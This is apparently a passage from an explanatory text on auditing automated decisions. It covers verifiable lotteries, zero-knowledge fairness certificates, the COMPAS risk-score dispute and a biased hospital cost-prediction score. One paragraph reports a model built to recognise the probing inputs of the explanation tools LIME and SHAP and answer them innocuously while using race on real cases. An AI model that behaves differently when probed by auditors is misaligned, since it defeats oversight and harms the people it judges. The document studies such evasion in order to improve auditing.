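| Remainder with seed 8 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 10 | 7 | 2 and 3 |

Anyone who knows the seed gets the same winners every time. A real lottery would use a cryptographic function instead of this simple arithmetic, so that nobody could find patterns in the results.

Anyone who chose the seed alone could choose the winners, so several parties have to produce it together. Suppose the department chooses a number from 1 to 10 and publishes a commitment to it. Later, at a public ceremony, someone draws a ball numbered from 1 to 10. The seed is the sum of the two numbers, minus 10 if the sum is above 10. If the department committed to 4 and the ball shows 3, the seed is 7. The department cannot change its number after seeing the ball, and the people running the ceremony do not know the department's number when the ball is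 drawn. The seed is random as long as one of the two numbers is truly random and independent of the other. Kroll and colleagues suggest adding contributions from outside organisations or the applicants themselves, so that more people have reason to trust the result. A physical draw alone may not be enough. The 1969 lottery that drafted American men by birthday was biased by month of birth.

The department must also commit to the numbered list of applicants before anyone knows the seed. Otherwise, after learning that the seed was 7, it could renumber the applicants and give the winning numbers, 2 and 5, to people it favored.

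### Proving the result without showing the data

The department could now prove everything by opening the envelopes, but that would expose the applicants. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

A standard illustration uses two balls, one red and one green, that are otherwise identical. A man who cannot tell red from green doubts that they differ. He hides the balls behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them again to a friend who can see the colours. She then tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and she would be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is 1 in 2<sup>20</sup>, or about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, he is convinced that the colours differ, but he has not learned which ball is red.

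The proof for the lottery is far more complicated, but its logic is similar. The department proves that it knows a program and a list that match the published commitments, and that running the program on the list with this seed produces exactly the announced winners.

| When | What the department publishes | What this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Before applications open | A commitment to the program and to its own part of the seed | Changing the rule to suit particular applicants |
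| After applications close | A commitment to the ordered list | Changing or reordering entries later |
| At the draw | The seed, combined from several sources | Choosing the winners or repeating the draw |
| With the results | A zero-knowledge proof | Announcing winners the program did not select |

### What the proof leaves open

These four steps alone would not have caught the error of 2011. The department would have committed to the faulty program, run it, and proved truthfully that the winners came from it. Kroll and colleagues therefore also want an oversight body to open the committed code and compare it with the law. In this case, running the program on the same list with two different seeds would have been enough. If both runs produce the same winners, the program is ignoring the seed. For stronger assurance, programmers can use software verification, a set of methods for proving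 mathematically that a program has a certain property for every possible input. Verification is expensive, and it only proves that the program meets its written specification, which may itself be wrong.

The department could also add invented people to the list of applicants before committing to it. If one of them won, the department could give the place to anyone it liked. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to prove a list contains no such entries, and point to research on secure electronic voting for methods.

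Above all, a proof of procedural regularity does not show that the rule is fair or wise. A lottery open only to people whose surnames begin with A would pass every step in the table. Such a proof also cannot settle whether the government should hold a lottery at all, which is now the main dispute. The government suspended the issuing of diversity visas in December 2025. Rahman's *Green card update* (2026) reports that, as of 2 November 2026, registration for the 2027 lottery had not opened and an appeals court had put on hold an order to open it. The State Department's *Update on Diversity Visa (DV) Program 2026* (2025) announced that, in the last completed selection, a small number of entrants from Cuba, whose natives were ineligible that year, may have seen a false notice that they had been selected.

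### Fairness certificates for trained models

Kroll and colleagues suggest that a lender could use the same tools to prove that each applicant's credit score would have been the same if the opposite gender had been entered. Such a proof would rule out direct use of gender, but the model could still use a proxy for it.

Later researchers have tried to prove statements about a model's results across whole groups. The usual measure is demographic parity, which compares selection rates. A model passes if

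|P(selected | group A) − P(selected | group B)| ≤ θ,

where θ is a limit that the auditor makes public. In the housing allowance example, the city flags 16% of group A and 32% of group B, so the difference is 0.16. If θ is 0.05, the city cannot produce a valid proof.

*OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) describes one such proof. The company commits to its model and to a set of cases. For each case it proves, in zero knowledge, that the committed model gave the recorded decision. Sealed counters track how many people are in each group and how many of them the model selected. At the end the company proves that the difference between the groups' selection rates is within the limit. The auditor sees neither the model nor the individual cases. The company may set a separate threshold for each group to meet the limit, so two applicants with the same score can receive different decisions.

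An earlier system, Confidential-PROFITT (Ali Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2023), proves that a decision tree is a valid and fair result of training on a given dataset. This takes less than two minutes, according to the survey *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023). *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) extended certificates to neural networks. These certificates prove individual fairness, which means that the model treats similar people similarly whatever their group. The computation required has fallen quickly since then. Below, a parameter is a number that a model learns in training.

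| System | Model | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential-PROFITT | Decision tree | Under 2 minutes per model |
| FairProof | Neural network, 130 parameters | 236 seconds per decision while the client waits, plus 80 seconds offline |
| OATH | Neural network, 42.5 million parameters | 0.23 seconds per decision while the client waits, plus 9.7 seconds offline |
| FairZK | Model with 47 million parameters | 343 seconds per proof |

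The figures for FairProof and OATH come from Franzese and colleagues' own comparison, and the four systems do not all prove the same thing. OATH is fast for the client because it postpones the heavy computation. Each client sends the auditor a commitment to their question and the answer they received, and the auditor later checks a random sample, whose size hardly grows with the number of clients. *FairZK* (2025) saves time by calculating fairness from the model's parameters and summary information about the inputs, without running the model on individual cases.

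### Fair on which data?

A certificate of group fairness applies only to the data on which fairness was measured. Confidential-PROFITT certifies fairness on the training data, which the company supplies. Franzese and colleagues object that a company could choose data on which its model looks fair, or could certify one model and then use another. OATH addresses both problems by auditing decisions that real clients received. But it assumes that the company, the auditor and the clients do not collude, that every client is a real person, and that clients enter their details truthfully. It also requires data on each client's group, which many operators do not record.

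Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, reviewed nine published schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable, because a certificate could be valid for the audited data without showing much about new cases. In their remedy, as in the lottery, the commitment comes first. The company commits to its model before the auditor draws fresh data. This also lets them calculate how well a result holds for new cases. With 10,000 fresh cases, a model whose true error rate is more than four percentage points above the permitted rate has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing an accuracy audit. The calculation assumes that future applicants resemble those in the sample.

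The choice of measure matters as much as the data. The city could obtain a valid certificate of equal false discovery rates even though its false positive rates are far apart. Certificates that use error rates also depend on the labels. If caseworkers were quicker to mark group B's claims as incorrect, the certified error rates would include their biased findings.

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) points out that all these methods require the company to run the protocol, including Waiwitlikhit and colleagues' 2024 protocol for audits that reveal neither the model nor the data. Godinot and colleagues' own method needs less computation and hides the auditor's questions from the company, but the company still has to answer them. A regulator therefore needs the legal power to demand such a proof, and must decide which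 measure to use and what limit the company has to meet.

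## COMPAS: judging a secret court risk score by its outcomes

COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Its maker, Northpointe, now called equivant, treats the formula as a trade secret. In 2016 journalists tested the score without the company's cooperation, using only public records to compare old scores with defendants' later arrests. They concluded that the score was biased against Black defendants. The company replied that it treated both races alike, and both sides could cite the same table of results as evidence.

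### What COMPAS predicts and what stays secret

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, it dates from the 1990s and takes its input from 137 questions. These cover topics such as criminal history, whether the defendant's parents ever went to jail, and how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs. Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that race is not an input.

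The software produces separate scores for the risk of any new offence (general recidivism), of a violent offence, and of failing to appear in court. Each score runs from 1 to 10, and the company labels 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The scores rank defendants against a comparison group, so a 10 means that someone is in the riskiest tenth of that group, not that they are certain to reoffend.

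Broward County in Florida used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections chose COMPAS in 2012 to help its officers plan supervision and treatment. Officers then attached the scores to the reports that judges read before sentencing. The developer had said he did not design COMPAS for sentencing, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016).

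The company has published the general form of the calculation. The violence score, for example, is a weighted sum of the person's age, their age at first arrest, and subscores for violence, for education and work, and for breaking the terms of earlier supervision. But the documentation writes every weight as "w" without giving its value, so a defendant can learn that employment counts but not how much losing a job raises the score.

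### Matching scores to later arrests

The investigative newsroom ProPublica obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County had assessed in 2013 and 2014. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the reporters kept only the scores of the 11,757 people assessed before trial, downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website, and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong.

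They counted a person as a recidivist if police arrested them for a new offence within two years of the score. This followed the company's guide, which says the score predicts a new misdemeanour or felony in that period. They left out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. To compare error rates, they used data on 7,214 people and treated a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending. The counts for Black and white defendants were as follows.

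| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not rearrested, score 1–4 | 990 | 1,139 |
| Not rearrested, score 5–10 | 805 | 349 |
| Rearrested, score 1–4 | 532 | 461 |
| Rearrested, score 5–10 | 1,369 | 505 |
| All | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 1,901 / 3,696 = 51.4% | 966 / 2,454 = 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 805 / 1,795 = 44.8% | 349 / 1,488 = 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 532 / 1,901 = 28.0% | 461 / 966 = 47.7% |
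| False discovery rate | 805 / 2,174 = 37.0% | 349 / 854 = 40.9% |

Among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a score of 5 or more. The false negative rate, which is the share of rearrested people whom the score had rated low, was much higher for white defendants.

Some critics said a cutoff of 5 was too low. Raising it to 8 lowered the false positive rates to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, but increased the ratio between them.

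ProPublica's dataset contained a serious mistake. People scored late in the period had less than two years of follow-up, and the reporters removed them only if they had not been rearrested. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that this inflated the overall rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The false positive and false negative rates barely changed, because each is calculated within one outcome group. The false discovery rate does change because it depends on the sizes of both groups. If the error rates stay the same, a rearrest rate of 36.2% means that about 52% of the people flagged were rearrested, instead of 61%.

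### The company's reply

Northpointe researchers William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Tim Brennan responded in July 2016 with essentially the comparison in the last row of the table. Among defendants who scored 5 or more, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were rearrested. A flag was therefore about equally reliable for both groups, and slightly more reliable for Black defendants.

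Statisticians call this predictive parity. A related standard, calibration, requires each score, such as a 7, to correspond to the same risk for Black and white defendants. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) found that COMPAS was approximately calibrated by race and also met predictive parity at the cutoffs in dispute. Without calibration, judges would have to interpret the same score differently depending on the defendant's race.

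In a reply quoted in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), ProPublica accepted that about 60% of defendants rated higher risk reoffended, whatever their race. It objected that the wrong predictions overstated the risk of Black defendants and understated that of white defendants.

### Why both sides could be right

Simple arithmetic connects the two measures. Among N defendants with base rate p, pN are rearrested. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of these that the score fails to flag, so the number of correct flags is (1 − FNR) × pN.

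The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flags that are correct, or one minus the false discovery rate. If the PPV is 60%, there are 40 wrong flags for every 60 correct ones. The number of wrong flags is therefore the number of correct flags times (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing this by the (1 − p)N people who were not rearrested gives the false positive rate (FPR):

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

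The Broward County figures fit, apart from rounding:

- Black defendants: 1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720 = 0.448
- White defendants: 0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523 = 0.235

If the company had built a score that had a PPV of 60% in both groups and missed 40% of the recidivists in each, the last two factors would be 0.667 and 0.6 for both groups. The false positive rates would still differ, at 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants, because the first factor depends only on the base rate. With unequal base rates, an imperfect score that has the same PPV in both groups must have unequal false positive rates, unequal false negative rates, or both.

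The base rates explain only part of the gap that ProPublica found. The false positive rate was 1.91 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and the base rates alone account for a factor of 1.63. COMPAS also caught a larger share of Black recidivists, which multiplies the ratio by 1.38, and its flags were slightly more reliable for Black defendants, which multiplies it by 0.85. The formula proves that some imbalance was unavoidable once Northpointe had chosen predictive parity, but its size also depended on the score and the cutoff.

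Chouldechova calculated that lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the rate for white defendants, while keeping flags equally reliable, would mean missing about 70% of Black recidivists, up from 28%. The alternative is to give up predictive parity. Even a small difference in PPV between the groups allows many more combinations of error rates. One way to give up parity is to set a different cutoff for each group, but then two defendants with the same score could be treated differently because of their race.

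The choice between measures matters most when a high score brings a harsher penalty. Suppose a score of 5 or more adds 12 months to a sentence. Among people who would not be rearrested, Black defendants would serve on average 12 × (0.448 − 0.235) = 2.6 months longer than white defendants. Equally reliable flags would not prevent this. If a high score instead brought help, such as drug treatment, a false positive would do less harm, and missing someone who needed the help might be the worse error. The same conflict between measures arose later when Amsterdam tested a welfare fraud model.

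### What an arrest record leaves out

Courts care about whether people commit new crimes, but nobody can observe that directly, so both sides counted arrests instead. A US hospital risk score had a similar problem with its choice of target. According to FBI figures for 2015 that Chouldechova cites, police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Many people listed in the table as "not rearrested" may therefore have committed another offence. Some of those rearrested may not have committed the offence they were arrested for.

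If police missed offenders at the same rate in every group, base rates would be too low everywhere, but comparisons between groups would suffer less than they do under uneven policing. For example, courts might release 1,000 defendants in each of two neighbourhoods, and 400 in each might commit a new crime within two years. If police arrest 60% of these offenders in the heavily patrolled neighbourhood and 30% in the other, the records will contain 240 recidivists from the first and 120 from the second. The two groups will then appear to have base rates of 24% and 12%, even though they reoffended at the same rate.

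A model trained on these records would rate people from the first neighbourhood as twice as dangerous. It could do so without an address, by using any input that differs between the two places, such as the number of earlier arrests, which is higher where police patrol more. A tester who checked the scores against later arrests would find them perfectly calibrated, since 24% and 12% are the shares that police arrest. Outside testing cannot detect the error when the tester's evidence contains it too.

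The central question in the dispute is how much of the gap in Broward County's base rates comes from policing, which is unknown. If the gap reflects real differences in offending, the formula describes a hard trade-off. If it reflects where police look for crime, some of the "risk" that COMPAS predicts is a person's exposure to the police, and predictive parity only shows that the score predicts this exposure equally well for both races.

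### What Eric Loomis asked to see

In Wisconsin, prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS bar charts that rated him high for all three kinds of risk. It also warned that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The judge still gave the risk assessment as one reason for refusing probation, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under supervision. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

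Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that he had a constitutional right to be sentenced on accurate information, and that he could not check the accuracy of his score without knowing how COMPAS weighs and combines its factors. He also objected to being judged on group data instead of as an individual, and to the score taking his sex into account.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Loomis's appeal without a dissent. Bradley (2016), writing for the court in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, reasoned that Loomis had seen everything the judge saw. His report listed 21 questions with their answers, including 12 earlier arrests, and he could correct any wrong answers. He could also argue that other evidence made the score unreliable.

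This protects a defendant against a clerical error but not against a bad formula. If two of the 12 arrests had belonged to someone else, Loomis could have had the number corrected. He still could not have shown how much the error had raised his score, or that the formula gave arrests too much weight.

Neither side in court could prove how COMPAS used sex, because the formula was secret. The state said that COMPAS used sex only to compare men with other men when converting their results into a score from 1 to 10. Loomis said that COMPAS might count being male as a risk in itself. The court ruled that using sex was acceptable either way because it made the scores more accurate. ProPublica's figures suggest that how the score treats sex matters. In Broward County, 61.2% of men rated high risk reoffended within two years but only 47.5% of women, so the same label meant a lower risk for women.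 The company sold a separate version for women, but the county did not use it.

The court did restrict the use of the scores. Judges may consider them, but may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. A score also may not be the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision in the community. Judges must give independent reasons for the sentence. Every report with a COMPAS score must warn the judge that:

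- the company keeps the weights secret
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals
- some studies suggest that they overstate the risk of minority defendants
- nobody has yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population
- its designers did not develop it for sentencing

A warning is a weak safeguard if the judge cannot tell how far to discount the score. In a separate opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court's own "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers how it worked and received few answers. Over her objection, the court had refused the company's offer to file a brief about the tool's history and accuracy. The trial judge later said that he would have given the same sentence without the score, which helped the state's case but left it unclear what purpose the score had served.

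### Short rules that predict about as well

The secrecy of COMPAS is harder to defend because its predictions are not unusually good. One common measure of accuracy is how often, in random pairs of defendants where only one reoffends, that defendant had the higher score. Guessing would give 50%. ProPublica calculated 63.6% for COMPAS. Northpointe had found 68% in its own study, which described anything from 60% to 70% as low to moderate accuracy. Some official evaluations were a little more favourable, with New York reporting 71% and California reporting 70% for general recidivism but less for violence.

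In 2018 the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared COMPAS with people with no expertise. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* describes how they recruited 400 participants online and showed each 50 short descriptions of real defendants from ProPublica's data. The participants' predictions of whether a defendant would reoffend within two years were correct 62% of the time on average, compared with 65% for COMPAS. Dressel and Farid also found that a simple formula using only age and number of earlier convictions did about as well as COMPAS.

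In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant made two objections. It said that Dressel and Farid had not tested their results on an independent sample, and that they were wrong to describe COMPAS as using 137 inputs, because most of the questions assess a person's needs and do not affect the risk score. The second objection is fair, but it does not change the accuracy figures. According to a breakdown of the company's documentation by the Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and her colleagues, each of the two recidivism scores appears to draw on 26 questions plus two ages.

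A more substantial reply, *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got almost the same result when participants learned after each answer whether they had been right, as they had in the original. Judges get no such immediate feedback. Without it, participants did worse than statistical models, and the models also did better when they had more information about each case. This is good evidence that formulas can outperform unaided human judgment, but not that the formula has to be complicated or secret.

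Rudin's group has built formulas that are neither. One of their rule lists, learned from the Broward County data, fits in a few lines. It predicts a rearrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences
- anyone with more than three earlier offences

For everyone else, the list predicts no rearrest, and it is about as accurate as COMPAS. A defendant can apply it without a computer and easily trace an error in his record. If a clerk had entered four earlier offences instead of three for a 40-year-old man, the man could show that this mistake alone had changed the prediction.

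The review *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice* also found that logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted factors, predicted recidivism about as well as more complex methods. But a rule that people can inspect can still be unfair. The list above counts youth and a long police record against a defendant, and it was trained on the same arrests. Its advantage is that a legislature or a defence lawyer can see this and object to it.

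### Rudin's case against explaining a secret model

An alternative to replacing an opaque model is to keep it and add an explanation. Rudin argued in 2019 that this is a mistake in high-stakes decisions. An explanation produced after the fact is a second, simpler model that approximates the first. Unless it matches the original perfectly, in which case nobody needs the original, it explains some decisions wrongly, and a defendant cannot tell whether his is one of them. Even when its outputs match, it may use different inputs, such as race where the original used age.

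Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) accuse ProPublica of this kind of error in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*. Besides counting COMPAS's wrong predictions, ProPublica's reporters had fitted a regression, a statistical model of how COMPAS scores vary with a defendant's characteristics. They concluded that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than white defendants with the same criminal history, age, sex and later record. Rudin's group argues that this result depended on how the regression handled age.

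Rudin and colleagues worked out the role of age from the lowest scores. If COMPAS adds up its factors as documented, people with no criminal history and no other risk factors should have the lowest possible score for their age. The documentation gives age a single fixed weight, so these lowest scores should form a straight line when plotted against age. Instead they formed a curve, with the lowest raw score for general recidivism falling by about 0.056 points per year up to age 33, by 0.032 up to 50, and by 0.021 after that. When they subtracted this curve from the scores, Rudin and colleagues no longer needed race to explain what was left.

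They describe ProPublica's regression as assuming a straight-line relationship with age, which is not quite accurate. Its published table sorts people into under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. The criticism still has force, since such wide bands put a defendant of 26 and one of 44 in the same group. If Black defendants were younger on average within each band, some of the effect of youth would show up in the regression as an effect of race.

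The critique by Rudin and colleagues is also limited, because they lacked the answers to many of the COMPAS questions, including all those on work, education and drug use. They acknowledge that only the designers could confirm their reconstruction. Their result shows that COMPAS may not depend on race beyond race's link with age and criminal history, but does not prove it.

The critique also does not affect ProPublica's main finding, because the false positive rates of 44.8% and 23.5% come from counting people and require no assumption about the formula. But it does change how to interpret those rates. Rudin and colleagues found that a model using only age was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. A large gap in error rates therefore does not show that race is a hidden input, though the gap affects the same people whatever its cause.

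A company with something to hide can also fool software that generates explanations. Two popular programs, LIME and SHAP, estimate which inputs mattered by feeding a model many slightly altered cases. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that Dylan Slack and colleagues fooled both programs on recidivism data in 2020. They built a model that detected the altered cases and gave harmless answers to them, but based its predictions for real defendants on race.

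Companies usually defend secrecy by arguing that nobody will invest in developing a tool that competitors can copy. Rudin and colleagues accept that Northpointe put years of research into COMPAS, but answer that academics already produce equally accurate models at no cost to the courts. Someone would still have to maintain such a model and check it on each local population, and no company is contracted to do this for a free rule list.

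### The tool and the dispute in 2026

COMPAS remains in use, and *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) describes it as widely used. There is now broad agreement about the arithmetic in the original dispute, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that both parties were right.

Researchers now disagree about whether making the score fairer would make it less accurate. Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues argued in 2017 that meeting the usual fairness standards reduces public safety, because courts would release more people who go on to offend. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that this argument relies on arrests to measure accuracy. If arrest data overstate how often Black defendants offend, a fairness constraint that moves predictions away from those data may bring them closer to actual crime.

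They also compared Black defendants with otherwise similar people in ProPublica's data, using three methods designed to isolate the effect of race, and found that the Black defendants' risk scores were 12% to 19% higher. These methods can adjust only for what the data contain, so the objection about missing questionnaire answers applies here too. ProPublica assembled these records from scores that the finished COMPAS tool had already given, so the paper is wrong to call them the tool's training data.

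Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's point about accuracy is sound in principle, but how much it matters in practice depends on how distorted the arrest records are. They note that no reliable figures exist on who commits crimes. Without such figures, there are only weak grounds for treating the gap in base rates as a fact about behaviour, and Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cannot show that a fairer score would predict crime better.

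Much of this research still relies on one Florida county's scores from 2013 and 2014. The Wisconsin Supreme Court warned in 2016 that such tools need constant checking as populations change, and the Florida records cannot show how the score performs on today's defendants.

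## A US hospital risk score: predicting the wrong quantity accurately

Optum, a division of the health insurer UnitedHealth, sells Impact Pro, a program that American hospitals have used to pick out patients for extra care. In 2019 researchers found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, even though the score predicted future medical costs about equally well for both groups. The researchers could check the score against patients' health as well as their costs because hospitals hold diagnoses and blood tests as well as bills. The people who tested COMPAS could compare it only with arrests, which are a flawed record of crime.

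Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and Sendhil Mullainathan published the study in *Science* as *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). The Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identified the product as Impact Pro. By industry estimates, hospitals and insurers apply tools of this type to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

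### Why the designers predicted cost

Hospitals used the score to select patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. These programmes are expensive, so hospitals want to enrol the patients who would benefit most. They cannot observe that benefit in advance, so they assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most.

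Because no database records patients' need for care directly, the designers trained the model to predict a patient's total medical spending in the coming year. Insurers record every payment, and sicker patients usually cost more. Hospitals also wanted the programmes to save money, because their contracts with insurers made them bear part of the financial risk. Predicting cost was standard in the industry, and the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used models by how accurately they did so.

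The inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs. The designers left out race. At the hospital in the study, patients with scores in the top 3% automatically qualified for the programme. The hospital referred patients above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who saw further information and considered whether to enrol them.

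### Comparing the score with patients' health

Obermeyer and colleagues studied the hospital's primary care patients under these contracts from 2013 to 2015. Their main sample had 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white and no other race. All had insurance. Counting each year of a patient's care separately gave about 100,000 patient-years.

The researchers counted each patient's active chronic conditions, such as diabetes or heart failure, in the year the score was meant to predict. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average, 26% more than the white patients' average of 3.8. Diagnoses depend on seeing a doctor, so this count may miss illness in people with poor access to care. But laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, with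 more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. The researchers estimated from earlier studies that the difference in blood sugar control alone implied a 30% difference in mortality.

They then simulated a selection without this gap. They compared a white patient above the threshold with a Black patient below it and swapped the two if the white patient had fewer chronic conditions, repeating this until the patients at the margin were equally sick. At the threshold for automatic selection, the swaps raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

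No real score is likely to reach the 46.5% benchmark, because the simulation uses health records from the year being predicted, which a hospital does not have when it selects patients. The simulation also equalises illness, which may differ from how much each patient would gain from the programme.

### Why an accuracy test would have passed it

An auditor could have tested the score for calibration, the standard that COMPAS approximately met. For a score R and an outcome Y, it requires:

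E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white]

Black and white patients with the same risk score had similar costs the following year. At the median score, costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, they averaged $35,541 and $34,059. But at the same score, the two groups differed in their number of chronic conditions. An auditor who accepted cost as the label, as the designers did, would therefore have found almost no bias.

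A comparison of selection rates would have been even more misleading, because it would have suggested that the score favoured Black patients. They made up 12% of the patient-years but 17.7% of the top 3% of scores, giving a selection rate of about 4.5%, against 2.8% for white patients. But Black patients were also much sicker on average, with 1.9 active conditions against 1.2, and the higher selection rate did not fully reflect this difference.

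The discrepancy arose because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Their costs were lower for inpatient surgery and specialists, but higher for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poor transport, demands from work and child care, distrust of the health system, and doctors' prejudices. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors. Patients who saw a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care.

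In an invented example, two women have the same four chronic conditions. One sees her specialists regularly, and her care costs $12,000 a year. The other cannot get time off work and misses appointments, and her care costs $8,000. If patients with predicted costs above $10,000 get a nurse, a model that predicts both costs perfectly will select the first woman and not the second. This can happen without any data on race, because last year's claims already reflect how little care the second woman received. If Black patients are more often in her position, the model will underrate their needs on average, and predicting costs more accurately would only reproduce the difference in spending more closely.

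Using race as an explicit input can also cause harm. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* describes a formula for kidney function with a race adjustment that implies Black people have healthier kidneys than otherwise similar white people, which could restrict Black patients' access to transplants. An auditor who checked only whether race was an input would have caught the kidney formula but missed the problem with the cost score.

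### Changing the target

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models of their own on the hospital's data. The models all left out race and differed only in the target they predicted. The researchers tested them on the third of the data they had held back. The table shows the share of total cost and illness that each model's top 3% of patients accounted for.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the top 3% |
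|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group. The new model was worse at finding expensive patients, but almost as good at finding those with avoidable costs, meaning emergency visits and hospital stays. Being worse at finding expensive patients matters little here, because the evidence suggests that these programmes mainly prevent medical crises and do not reduce spending overall.

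The doctors who reviewed the scores did little to correct them. Of the patients the hospital enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance. If the hospital had picked the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level, the Black share would have been 26.9%.

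After finishing the analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on 3.7 million insured patients across the country. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then kept the inputs and training process but switched to a target that combined health with cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to build on this in a future version, with the researchers working unpaid. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that the findings concern one algorithm at one medical centre. The manufacturer's national analysis went beyond that centre but examined the same algorithm.

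Obermeyer said in Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* that makers should run basic audits before a product reaches patients. Milliman, which sells a competing score, tested its own product with similar measures (Milliman, 2020). Such audits may not need much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that a sample of 1,024 patients was enough to identify the least biased of three possible targets.

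*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* revisits the hospital case to study the choice of inputs, which also matters when the label is flawed. For example, living far from a clinic may lower a patient's spending without making her healthier. Adding distance to the inputs could then make the score better at predicting cost but worse at identifying need.

### What the designers intended

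On 25 October 2019, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, telling it to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* quotes the regulators as saying the results were unlawful in the state "whether intentional or not". UnitedHealth replied that the researchers had confirmed the model predicted cost very well, "which is what it was designed to do". Optum told Healthcare Finance News that the hospital's use of the model was misleading, because cost was only one of many factors in selecting patients.

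Optum had a point about the operator, since the hospital had decided to select the top 3% automatically. But Obermeyer and colleagues describe the algorithm's stated goal as predicting complex health needs. If so, accurate cost predictions do not show that it worked. Omar's *Unabashed Bias* describes how the manufacturer praised its product's accuracy while calling on hospitals to make sure underserved patients received effective care.

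The designers deliberately chose cost as the target because it was convenient and customary, and that choice produced the bias. Their stated aim, to find patients who needed help, was not discriminatory, and nothing in the study suggests that they intended to disadvantage Black patients. They may not have realised how strongly unequal access to care would affect the scores, but they could have found out, because researchers had known for at least two decades that Black patients receive less care for the same needs.

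An organisation tolerates such an effect if it learns about it and carries on anyway. A hospital would be doing this if it read the 2019 study and kept using the cost score unchanged because replacing it was too much trouble. The Australian government did this when it continued averaging incomes after critics had explained the errors. To establish this, an investigator needs dated records of who knew about the effect and which alternatives they considered, because the software alone doesn't show this.

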